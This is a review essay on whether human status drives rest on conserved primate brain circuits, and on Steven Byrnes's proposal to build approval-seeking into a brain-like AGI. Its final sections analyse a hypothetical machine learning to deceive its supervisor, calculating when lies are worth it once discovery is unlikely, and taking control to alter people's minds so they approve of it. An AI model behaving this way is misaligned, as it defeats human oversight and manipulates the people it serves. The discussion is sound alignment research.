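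The participants' brains also responded differently to better and worse players, even though the other players' scores could not affect their winnings and the researchers had told them to ignore the scores. When ranks could change, areas involved in emotion and in understanding other people's intentions also became active. Zink took this to mean that the processing of hierarchy "seems to be hard-wired". The experiment shows that adults care about rank even when it has no practical consequences. But these adults had spent their whole lives in schools, families and workplaces where rank does have consequences, so scans of their brains cannot be used to determine whether the response was inherited or learned.

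The superior players in this game were supposedly more skilled and could not hurt anyone, so the ranking looks more like prestige than dominance. But participants believed only that they were playing at the same time as the superior players, and gave them nothing. *Distinctive Roles of Medial Prefrontal Cortex Subregions in Strategic Conformity* comes closer to testing deference. Participants learned whether their preferences matched those of a higher-ranking or a lower-ranking partner. The ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex responded more strongly when participants agreed with the superior than with the inferior. People may enjoy agreeing with someone they respect, but they may also be relieved to avoid a clash with someone powerful, or take the superior's agreement as a sign that they are right.

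### Comparing admired superiors with feared ones

Researchers would have to compare brain responses to an admired superior and a feared one of equal rank to find out whether prestige has its own brain response. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (Niazi, 2026) found that almost no brain-imaging experiment separates freely given deference from rank in general, and could only propose such a comparison. Niazi's review was selective and may have missed a relevant study, but Tracy and Witkower also found no imaging study that directly compared responses to pride and to rank.

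Tracy and Witkower see a possible pattern across separate studies, in which the amygdala responds to dominance and the ventral striatum to prestige. That would fit with dominance causing fear and prestige causing attraction, but the evidence is thin. The macaque amygdala responds to rewards as well as threats, and many of the human studies created rank through contests. In Ligneul's *Social brains and divides* (2017), for example, participants competed against three opponents at judging which way most of a set of arrows pointed. They beat the opponents about 33%, 50% or 66% of the time and learned to rank them. The opponent who usually won was both the most skilled and the hardest to beat, so a response to his face could reflect respect, wariness or both.

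Brain responses also depend on the reason for a person's status. *Dissociable impacts of perceived race and ascribed status in event-related brain potentials* cites studies of a prefrontal region associated with positive judgements of people. This region responded less to people of high financial status than to people of low financial status, but moral status had the opposite effect. A brain response to high status in one experiment may therefore not appear in another that uses a different kind of status.

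Roberts, Palermo and Visser (2019), in *Effects of dominance and prestige based social status on competition*, compared dominance and prestige using a test of attention, without brain scans. When pictures flash past quickly, noticing one makes people likely to miss another that follows closely. The researchers used this effect to measure how much attention different faces took up. Participants gave more attention to low-dominance faces than to high-dominance ones, and prestige made no difference. This seems to conflict with evidence that people look more at high-ranking individuals, but the test measured a very early stage of seeing, when the features of a face may matter more than knowledge about the person. The result is weak evidence about how people respond to an expert they have known for years.

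### Which components are probably inherited

| Component of human status | Comparable evidence in other animals | Case for inheritance from earlier primates |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded posture after success | Displays of apes and monkeys, and of many distant species | Plausible, but convergence is possible |
| Shrinking posture in shame | Submissive displays in many species | Plausible for the posture, weaker for its human causes |
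| Interest in high-ranking individuals | Macaques give up juice to see them | Good, though the motive may be vigilance |
| Use of the amygdala and ventral striatum in responding to rank | Recordings in macaques, and striatal damage in lizards | Good, but neither region is a dedicated status circuit |
| Separate authentic and hubristic pride | None | Only assumed |
| Admiration for skill | Friendlier behaviour towards some skilled animals | Possible, but nobody has measured the feeling |
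| A brain response specific to prestige | None | Only assumed, and not yet shown in humans |

The strongest evidence is for noticing rank, which an animal needs to do whether it fears or likes its superiors. Chapais's theory also holds that people inherited an attraction to competent companions. The brain studies are consistent with that attraction, but their results would be much the same without it.

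They do not support Henrich and Gil-White either. If admiration were new in humans, the brain response during admiration should differ from a monkey's brain response to a useful, unthreatening companion, but researchers have not yet measured either response.

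## Could a brain-like AGI's status drives be modelled on conserved circuits?

An engineer who wanted a machine to care about people's good opinion would need to know why people care about it and specify which signals produce the reward. Neuroscientists can trace, record from and switch off particular groups of cells in a mouse, and less easily in a monkey, but can rarely do so in a healthy person. Animal experiments could supply much of the design if humans inherited the circuits behind prestige, but only some of the parts if those circuits are new.

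Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, studies how to give good motives to a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence with learning and motivation algorithms similar to those of the human brain. He does not count today's large language models as brain-like, and thinks they follow human norms for quite different reasons. He sees human social drives as a possible starting point for a safe design, but does not want to copy all of them.

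His views have changed considerably. In a note added in June 2026 to an earlier post, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, he said that very little of it still seemed worth reading. His current account comes from *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and from posts he wrote between November 2025 and July 2026.

### Why genes could not specify a desire for status

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, starts with random settings and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, roughly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified drives, such as aversion to pain and the pleasure of eating when hungry. Its rewards and penalties determine what the rest of the brain learns to pursue. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this division and compares the learning part to an artificial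 neural network. Many evolutionary psychologists would reject the division, because they think natural selection also built specialised ways of thinking into the mind.

A fear of spiders shows how the two parts work together. The brainstem has a crude detector for small things that skitter, including harmless ones such as centipedes. When the detector fires, the person tenses up and looks at whatever set it off. The Learning Subsystem learns which sights and thoughts go with this reaction, and can then trigger the reaction too. Eventually the person may tense up on hearing the word "spider", though no gene codes for that word.

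Suppose an apprentice hears from his cousin that the best canoe-builder in the village has praised his paddle. He is delighted, but his knowledge of the builder, the cousin and the paddle consists of connections his cortex formed during his lifetime. Nobody could have predicted which cells would represent them, so genes could not have wired those cells to a reward in advance. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

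He concludes that status is too abstract to be an innate goal, because no simple detector could recognise it in a boatyard, a chess club and a royal court alike. But genes could specify a reward for something simpler that often accompanies high status, and people would then learn to want status because it brings that reward. In the same way, an innate pleasure in eating can lead someone to book a table at a restaurant.

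Byrnes thinks the wish to be liked or admired has an innate basis, because it appears early in life and people find it hard to stop caring even when nothing else depends on it. Children could instead all learn this wish by finding that good things happen to people whom others like. Its early appearance is weak evidence against learning, since infants depend on other people's goodwill from birth and have plenty of chances to learn. Caring when nothing else depends on it is somewhat better evidence, though learned habits can also outlast their usefulness.

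### One circuit for compassion, spite and approval

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes an innate circuit that makes one person's feelings rewarding or unpleasant to another. It would work in five steps:

1. Detectors in the brainstem respond to a face, a voice or a way of walking, and switch on a signal that means, roughly, "another person".
2. Attention moves to that person and, for a fraction of a second, away from the observer's own bodily feelings.
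3. Cells that have learned to recognise the observer's own pleasure and displeasure now respond to the feelings that the observer associates with the other person. Because the "another person" signal is on, the Steering Subsystem treats these feelings as the other person's.
4. A setting that runs from friend to enemy determines whether the other person's pleasure feels good or bad.
5. The observer's bodily arousal, which rises when an encounter seems important, makes the reward or penalty larger.

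A rough formula for the reward is F × A × V. F is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, A is the observer's arousal, and V is how pleased the other person seems (negative for displeasure). Suppose an apprentice regards both his master and his neighbour as friends (F = 1), and both seem equally pleased (V = 2), but his arousal is 3 with the master and 1 with the neighbour. The master's pleasure then gives him a reward of 6, and the neighbour's gives him 2. If he came to see the master as an enemy (F = −1), the same pleasure would give him −6. The real relationship would be less simple, since Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

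This circuit would make people feel compassion for friends and spite towards enemies. Byrnes argues that it would also make them want approval, without any extra parts. The circuit responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face us or calls out to us. The other person is usually thinking about us at those moments, so the pleasure they show is often about us or something we have done. Byrnes calls the resulting reward Approval Reward. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), it is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other.

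On Byrnes's account, one circuit can produce both compassion and the wish for approval, but the balance depends on when it fires, so a person can have much of one and little of the other. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room, but reacts strongly to eye contact, will experience other people's feelings mostly when those people are attending to her. She will therefore learn to want admiration more than other people's happiness.

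This reply is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because the account can now explain people who have both motives and people who have only one. Byrnes does suggest that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but he had not checked whether they do.

Nobody has found the cells that would make up this circuit. Byrnes suspects that the friend-or-enemy setting consists of two groups of cells in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, because hunger and fullness work this way. He is confident about the division between learning and steering, but describes his specific circuits as speculative and "oversimplified at best".

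### From approval to status, norms and pride

Approval Reward would lead people to seek prestige, since admirers are usually pleased to see the person they admire. It would also make people want credit when things go well and fear blame when they go badly. Some writers treat all such behaviour as a strategy for gaining prestige. Byrnes thinks someone who brings a friend good news may just enjoy the friend's happy reaction, and that any gain in prestige is incidental. He admits both explanations predict nearly the same behaviour, so we probably cannot tell which is right by observing how people act.

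People would also follow the norms of those whose approval they value most. In Byrnes's example, 13-year-olds copy the tastes of 17-year-olds and ignore or even defy those of 40-year-olds. They may also mock a classmate for wearing the wrong jeans, because doing so leads their friends to associate them with the right ones.

Pride also requires imagining someone's approval, which produces a faint version of the reward. People can do this whenever they like, and Byrnes suspects that many do it thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) describes how someone whose role models celebrate honesty can come to take pride in being honest. In the discussion of that post, Byrnes adds that the role model could be a cartoon character or Jesus. Imagined approval would explain why some people stand by a principle that everyone around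 them scorns, which is hard to explain as a pursuit of status.

Byrnes attributes dominance to a separate "drive to feel feared". This drive would use similar parts but reward us for another person's fear or submission instead of their pleasure. His account therefore gives dominance and prestige different motives, as Henrich and Gil-White's does, but it does not imply that the prestige motive evolved later.

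### Copying the successful without an instinct for it

Information goods theory treats the tendency to copy respected people as a specific product of natural selection. Byrnes objects to proposals for innate drives of this kind because they describe what people do without identifying anything that a small group of cells could detect. A drive to copy "successful" people would face the same objection, since "successful" is as abstract as "high-status".

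He once explained such copying by ordinary learning. If Beth admires Alice and Alice skateboards, he argued, Beth's good feelings about Alice will spread to skateboarding, and Beth will want to try it. In 2025 he rejected this explanation because Beth's brain should gradually learn that thinking about Alice on a skateboard brings a reward and thinking about herself on one does not. That leaves his other explanation, that Beth expects Alice to like her more if she skateboards too.

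Wanting approval explains the spread of clothes and slang better than it explains learning from strangers. In the bystander experiment by Chudek, Heller and colleagues, the children were not protecting a friendship with the demonstrators, because they had none. Byrnes could reply that the children had already learned that what other people watch is usually worth watching. That may be true, but this explanation relies on general learning and leaves little for Approval Reward to explain.

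An evolved prestige bias could still meet Byrnes's objection if its trigger were simple enough. A brainstem detector might recognise several faces turned towards one person, though it could not recognise the best boat-builder in the village. If that sight raised an onlooker's arousal, the onlooker would pay more attention to that person and find their approval more rewarding. Selection could have favoured this reaction because it led learners to good teachers. People would still have to learn to treat a number on a screen like a crowd of faces, as participants in the dot experiment did when they followed counts of past copiers.

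Byrnes and Henrich also differ over whose approval people want. Byrnes used to think we want people's approval in proportion to how much we admire them. He now thinks how much we want it depends on how important our encounters with them feel, provided we see them as friends. Tall people can raise our arousal because they could beat us up, and bosses can because they can affect our lives. An intimidating boss's praise could then be as rewarding as an admired teacher's, which makes Henrich and Gil-White's distinction between fear and admiration less clear.

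### Could evolution have instilled an abstract goal after all?

*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges the claim that status is too abstract to be an innate goal. People plan for decades to become prestigious in careers that did not exist when humans evolved, and compete for standing on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. The post contrasts this with men's sexual preferences, which respond to visible features such as smooth skin and persist when a man learns a woman is infertile. It is hard to list visible features that people similarly want whether or not they bring prestige.

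Byrnes replied that the reward has to start with in-person meetings and then spreads to situations the brain represents similarly, such as online conversations. This can happen because the thoughts "I am happy" and "you are happy" share the concept of happiness, which the Steering Subsystem can recognise from the person's own experience. Genes would have no comparable way to make the thought of leaving many descendants rewarding.

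Another commenter suspected that the apparent precision is an illusion, perhaps because "status" is just our name for whatever people turn out to pursue in this area. He said that learning that grooming is a marker of status in some primates did not make him seek to be groomed. Byrnes made a similar point, adding that people might one day become addicted to flattering digital friends. If they chose a machine's praise over their standing among other people, this would suggest that the underlying drive is for approval.

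Byrnes accepts that people can want something abstract, as the forum example shows. But a learned goal could lead to the same decades of effort, so the example is not evidence that genes specified the goal.

Another objection is about how punishment began. Approval Reward can explain why people criticise rule-breakers once everyone understands that criticism shows what the critic values, but a reader asked how the habit could have begun before anyone understood this. Byrnes answered with the example of two sisters, one of whom wants pizza while the other wants sushi. Each makes the other's evening worse, so they get angry with each other for reasons unrelated to approval. Onlookers learn that people get angry at behaviour they dislike. After that, someone can criticise a liar to show an honest friend that she values honesty too.

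The answer depends on the sisters starting to see each other as enemies, and Byrnes said he had not worked out in detail how that happens. This gap is serious because the friend-or-enemy setting determines whether another person's approval is rewarding.

Another reader asked why evolution would have produced Approval Reward when a purely selfish person could please others whenever it was useful. Byrnes answered that humans, especially young ones, do not plan well enough to do this. People who cannot feel pain often injure themselves, even though they know injuries are bad for them. Similarly, a child who enjoys approval will build a good reputation without working out why it is useful. He expects a highly capable AGI to be able to calculate when to please people, so it would probably not care about their approval for its own sake unless its designers gave it a reason to.

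### What animals could contribute to the design

Byrnes does not claim that monkeys or apes have Approval Reward, but he discusses two experiments on rats. In one, rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and in the other, they freed trapped rats towards which they felt friendly. He considers it plausible that rodents have his circuit, or at least the part that produces compassion. He also mentions the simpler possibility that happy rats squeak in a certain way and other rats find the squeak rewarding. In an older comment on *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, he wrote that rodents might have no drive to feel liked or admired.

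The circuit Byrnes later proposed makes that doubt harder to maintain. If rats have the whole circuit, and react strongly when another rat turns towards them, they should have at least a simple form of Approval Reward. Rhesus macaques, however, stare as a threat, so the eye contact that he considers important in humans would often come from a hostile companion. A macaque would have to recognise approval from friendlier signs, such as a companion approaching to groom it.

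There is also less evidence than one might expect that other primates find social contact rewarding. In *Are conspecific social videos rewarding to chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)?*, Mulholland, Neal Webb and colleagues wrote that few studies, if any, had explicitly demonstrated it. The macaques that gave up juice to see pictures of companions are a partial exception, but they may not have cared what those companions thought of them.

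What an engineer could take from animals depends on which account of prestige is right.

| Account | What monkeys or mice could reveal | What would have to come from humans |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige arose with cumulative culture | How brains direct attention to other individuals and learn from their successes | How other people's deference makes someone worth copying, and why learners give something up for access |
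| Prestige grew out of primate rank | Which cells make a strong ally's company rewarding, and how this differs from fear | How the attraction spreads to many separate skills and leads to copying |
| People defer for benefits of any kind | How an animal learns which companions are useful, and how long its goodwill lasts | How people judge reputation and willingness to help, and why they honour services to a whole group |
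| Byrnes's account | How brains detect other individuals, set friend or enemy, and scale the reward by arousal | Whether being approved of is rewarding in itself, and how this develops into pride and norm-following |

Chapais's theory is most useful for studying monkeys, because it holds that they already have the central feeling. Many of the parts Byrnes proposes are simple and could be very old, so his account is more useful for research on mice. He thinks researchers could map all the connections in a mouse brain within years, and that this map would help identify the circuits.

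Engineers would not need to copy every part. Byrnes points out that software can already recognise human speech, so a machine would not need a copy of the brainstem's speech detector. A harder task would be identifying which patterns represent someone else's pleasure or anger in a system that has learned its own concepts. He would like a detailed model of human emotions for this purpose, but says nobody has one.

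A new function for prestige would not imply a new circuit, though the first row of the table may suggest that it does. Suppose an ancestor notices a companion's pleasure 100 times a day, and the companion is attending to the ancestor on 20 of those occasions. If every occasion brings one unit of reward, 20% of the reward comes from approval, so the animal will mainly learn to want its companions to be happy.

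Now suppose that a mutation triples the reward whenever a companion is paying attention to the animal. Approval now brings 60 units and the other occasions still bring 80, so approval accounts for 43% of the total. If the animal's descendants also come to rely more on face-to-face teaching, so that companions attend to them on 60 of the 100 occasions, approval brings 180 units out of 220, or 82%. These descendants will care a great deal about what others think of them, even though their brains have the same cells and connections as their ancestor's.

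If the mutation spread because learners who wanted approval got better teaching, prestige would have the function that Henrich and Gil-White proposed and would use an inherited circuit. An engineer who copied the ancestor's circuit would get the connections right but the strengths wrong. The machine might then be kind to people but care little about their opinion of it. Animal research could therefore show how the circuit works, but finding the strengths that produce human behavior would require studying people.

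### Honesty or the appearance of honesty

Even a perfect copy of the human drive might not be safe. In July 2026, Byrnes wrote that he would leave out spite and set the friend-or-enemy signal so that the machine always regarded people as friends. He would also need to balance compassion against other motives, because a machine that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. He hopes that Approval Reward would counteract this by making the machine respect people's own wishes and take pride in behaving well.

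Suppose the machine works for a supervisor named Hugh, who values honesty, and it receives a reward each time he is pleased with it. In the hopeful version, it learns that Hugh admires honest people, and when it has a chance to lie, it imagines how the lie would look to him. The thought is unpleasant, so it tells the truth. After this happens enough times, it thinks of itself as honest and dislikes lying even when Hugh will never find out.

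The same rewards could instead teach the machine to tell Hugh what he wants to hear, even though he sincerely values honesty. Suppose that it gives him 100 answers. Eighty are true and welcome, ten are true but unwelcome, and ten are false but welcome. Hugh does not notice that any are false, and he approves of all the welcome answers and none of the unwelcome ones. True answers have then earned approval 89% of the time, and false ones every time.

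Byrnes thinks this second lesson is easier to learn, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how honest the machine seems. Designers might try to stop changing its motives after it learns to be honest but before it learns to deceive. He doubts this would work, because he does not expect the machine to learn sincere honesty first.

Byrnes prefers to start from a different innate drive, a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. In his analogy, someone who loves the taste of wine may warm to other wine lovers, come to admire them, and then take pride in being a connoisseur like them. A machine that loved working things out might likewise come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing the same. Byrnes says he is still unsure about part of the mechanism, and that he may like the idea partly because it resembles his own temperament. Curiosity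 also doesn't guarantee candour, because a scientist can love finding out the truth and still hide a result that would embarrass a patron.

He favours using such a machine to study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people frankly what their options are. He writes that he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every alternative he can think of seems worse.

Greater power makes deceit more attractive because it reduces the risk of exposure. A lie is worthwhile when b > pL + h, where b is the approval gained by the lie, p is the chance that someone discovers it, L is the approval lost if they do, and h is the discomfort of acting against one's own self-image. Suppose that b is 1, L is 20, and the liar has no pride in honesty, so h is 0. A 10% chance of discovery means an expected loss of 2, which is enough to deter the lie. If the liar controls what others can find out, and the chance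 falls to 1%, the expected loss is only 0.2 and the lie is worthwhile. But if h is 1.5, the lie brings a net loss even when discovery is impossible.

The outcome then depends on whether h lasts when the machine knows that nobody can catch it. Byrnes expects it to last at least for a while. Someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may stay anxious despite knowing that the spider cannot get out. But fears can fade with safe experience, and discomfort about lying might likewise fade after many undiscovered lies.

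Byrnes's evidence that pride can outlast the fear of exposure comes mainly from introspection. He feels bad about lying even to people who would not much mind, but publicly disagreeing with someone hardly bothers him, even when he knows they will think less of him for it. He also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed humble through about thirty years of great power in Singapore. One person's introspection and one politician are a small sample, and as Byrnes acknowledges, Lee's power was not absolute. A commenter on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* objected that if humans have the same problem, they cannot be proof that it is solvable.

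Approval Reward can also go wrong in powerful people even when they do not lie. They can surround themselves with flatterers, because flattery is pleasant and they choose their company. They can avoid the sting of criticism by ignoring a critic, or by deciding that the critic is an enemy or does not matter. Fixing the friend-or-enemy signal in a machine would only prevent it from dismissing critics as enemies. It could still avoid them or treat them as unimportant.

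If a machine were powerful enough and wanted people to be pleased with it in the long run, it could take control and alter their minds until they adored it, instead of relying on flatterers. Their approval would then no longer depend on its skill, knowledge or kindness. Humans and other primates evolved among companions who could usually leave, refuse to help or band together against them, so neither offers a tested example of how an individual whom nobody can resist would seek approval.
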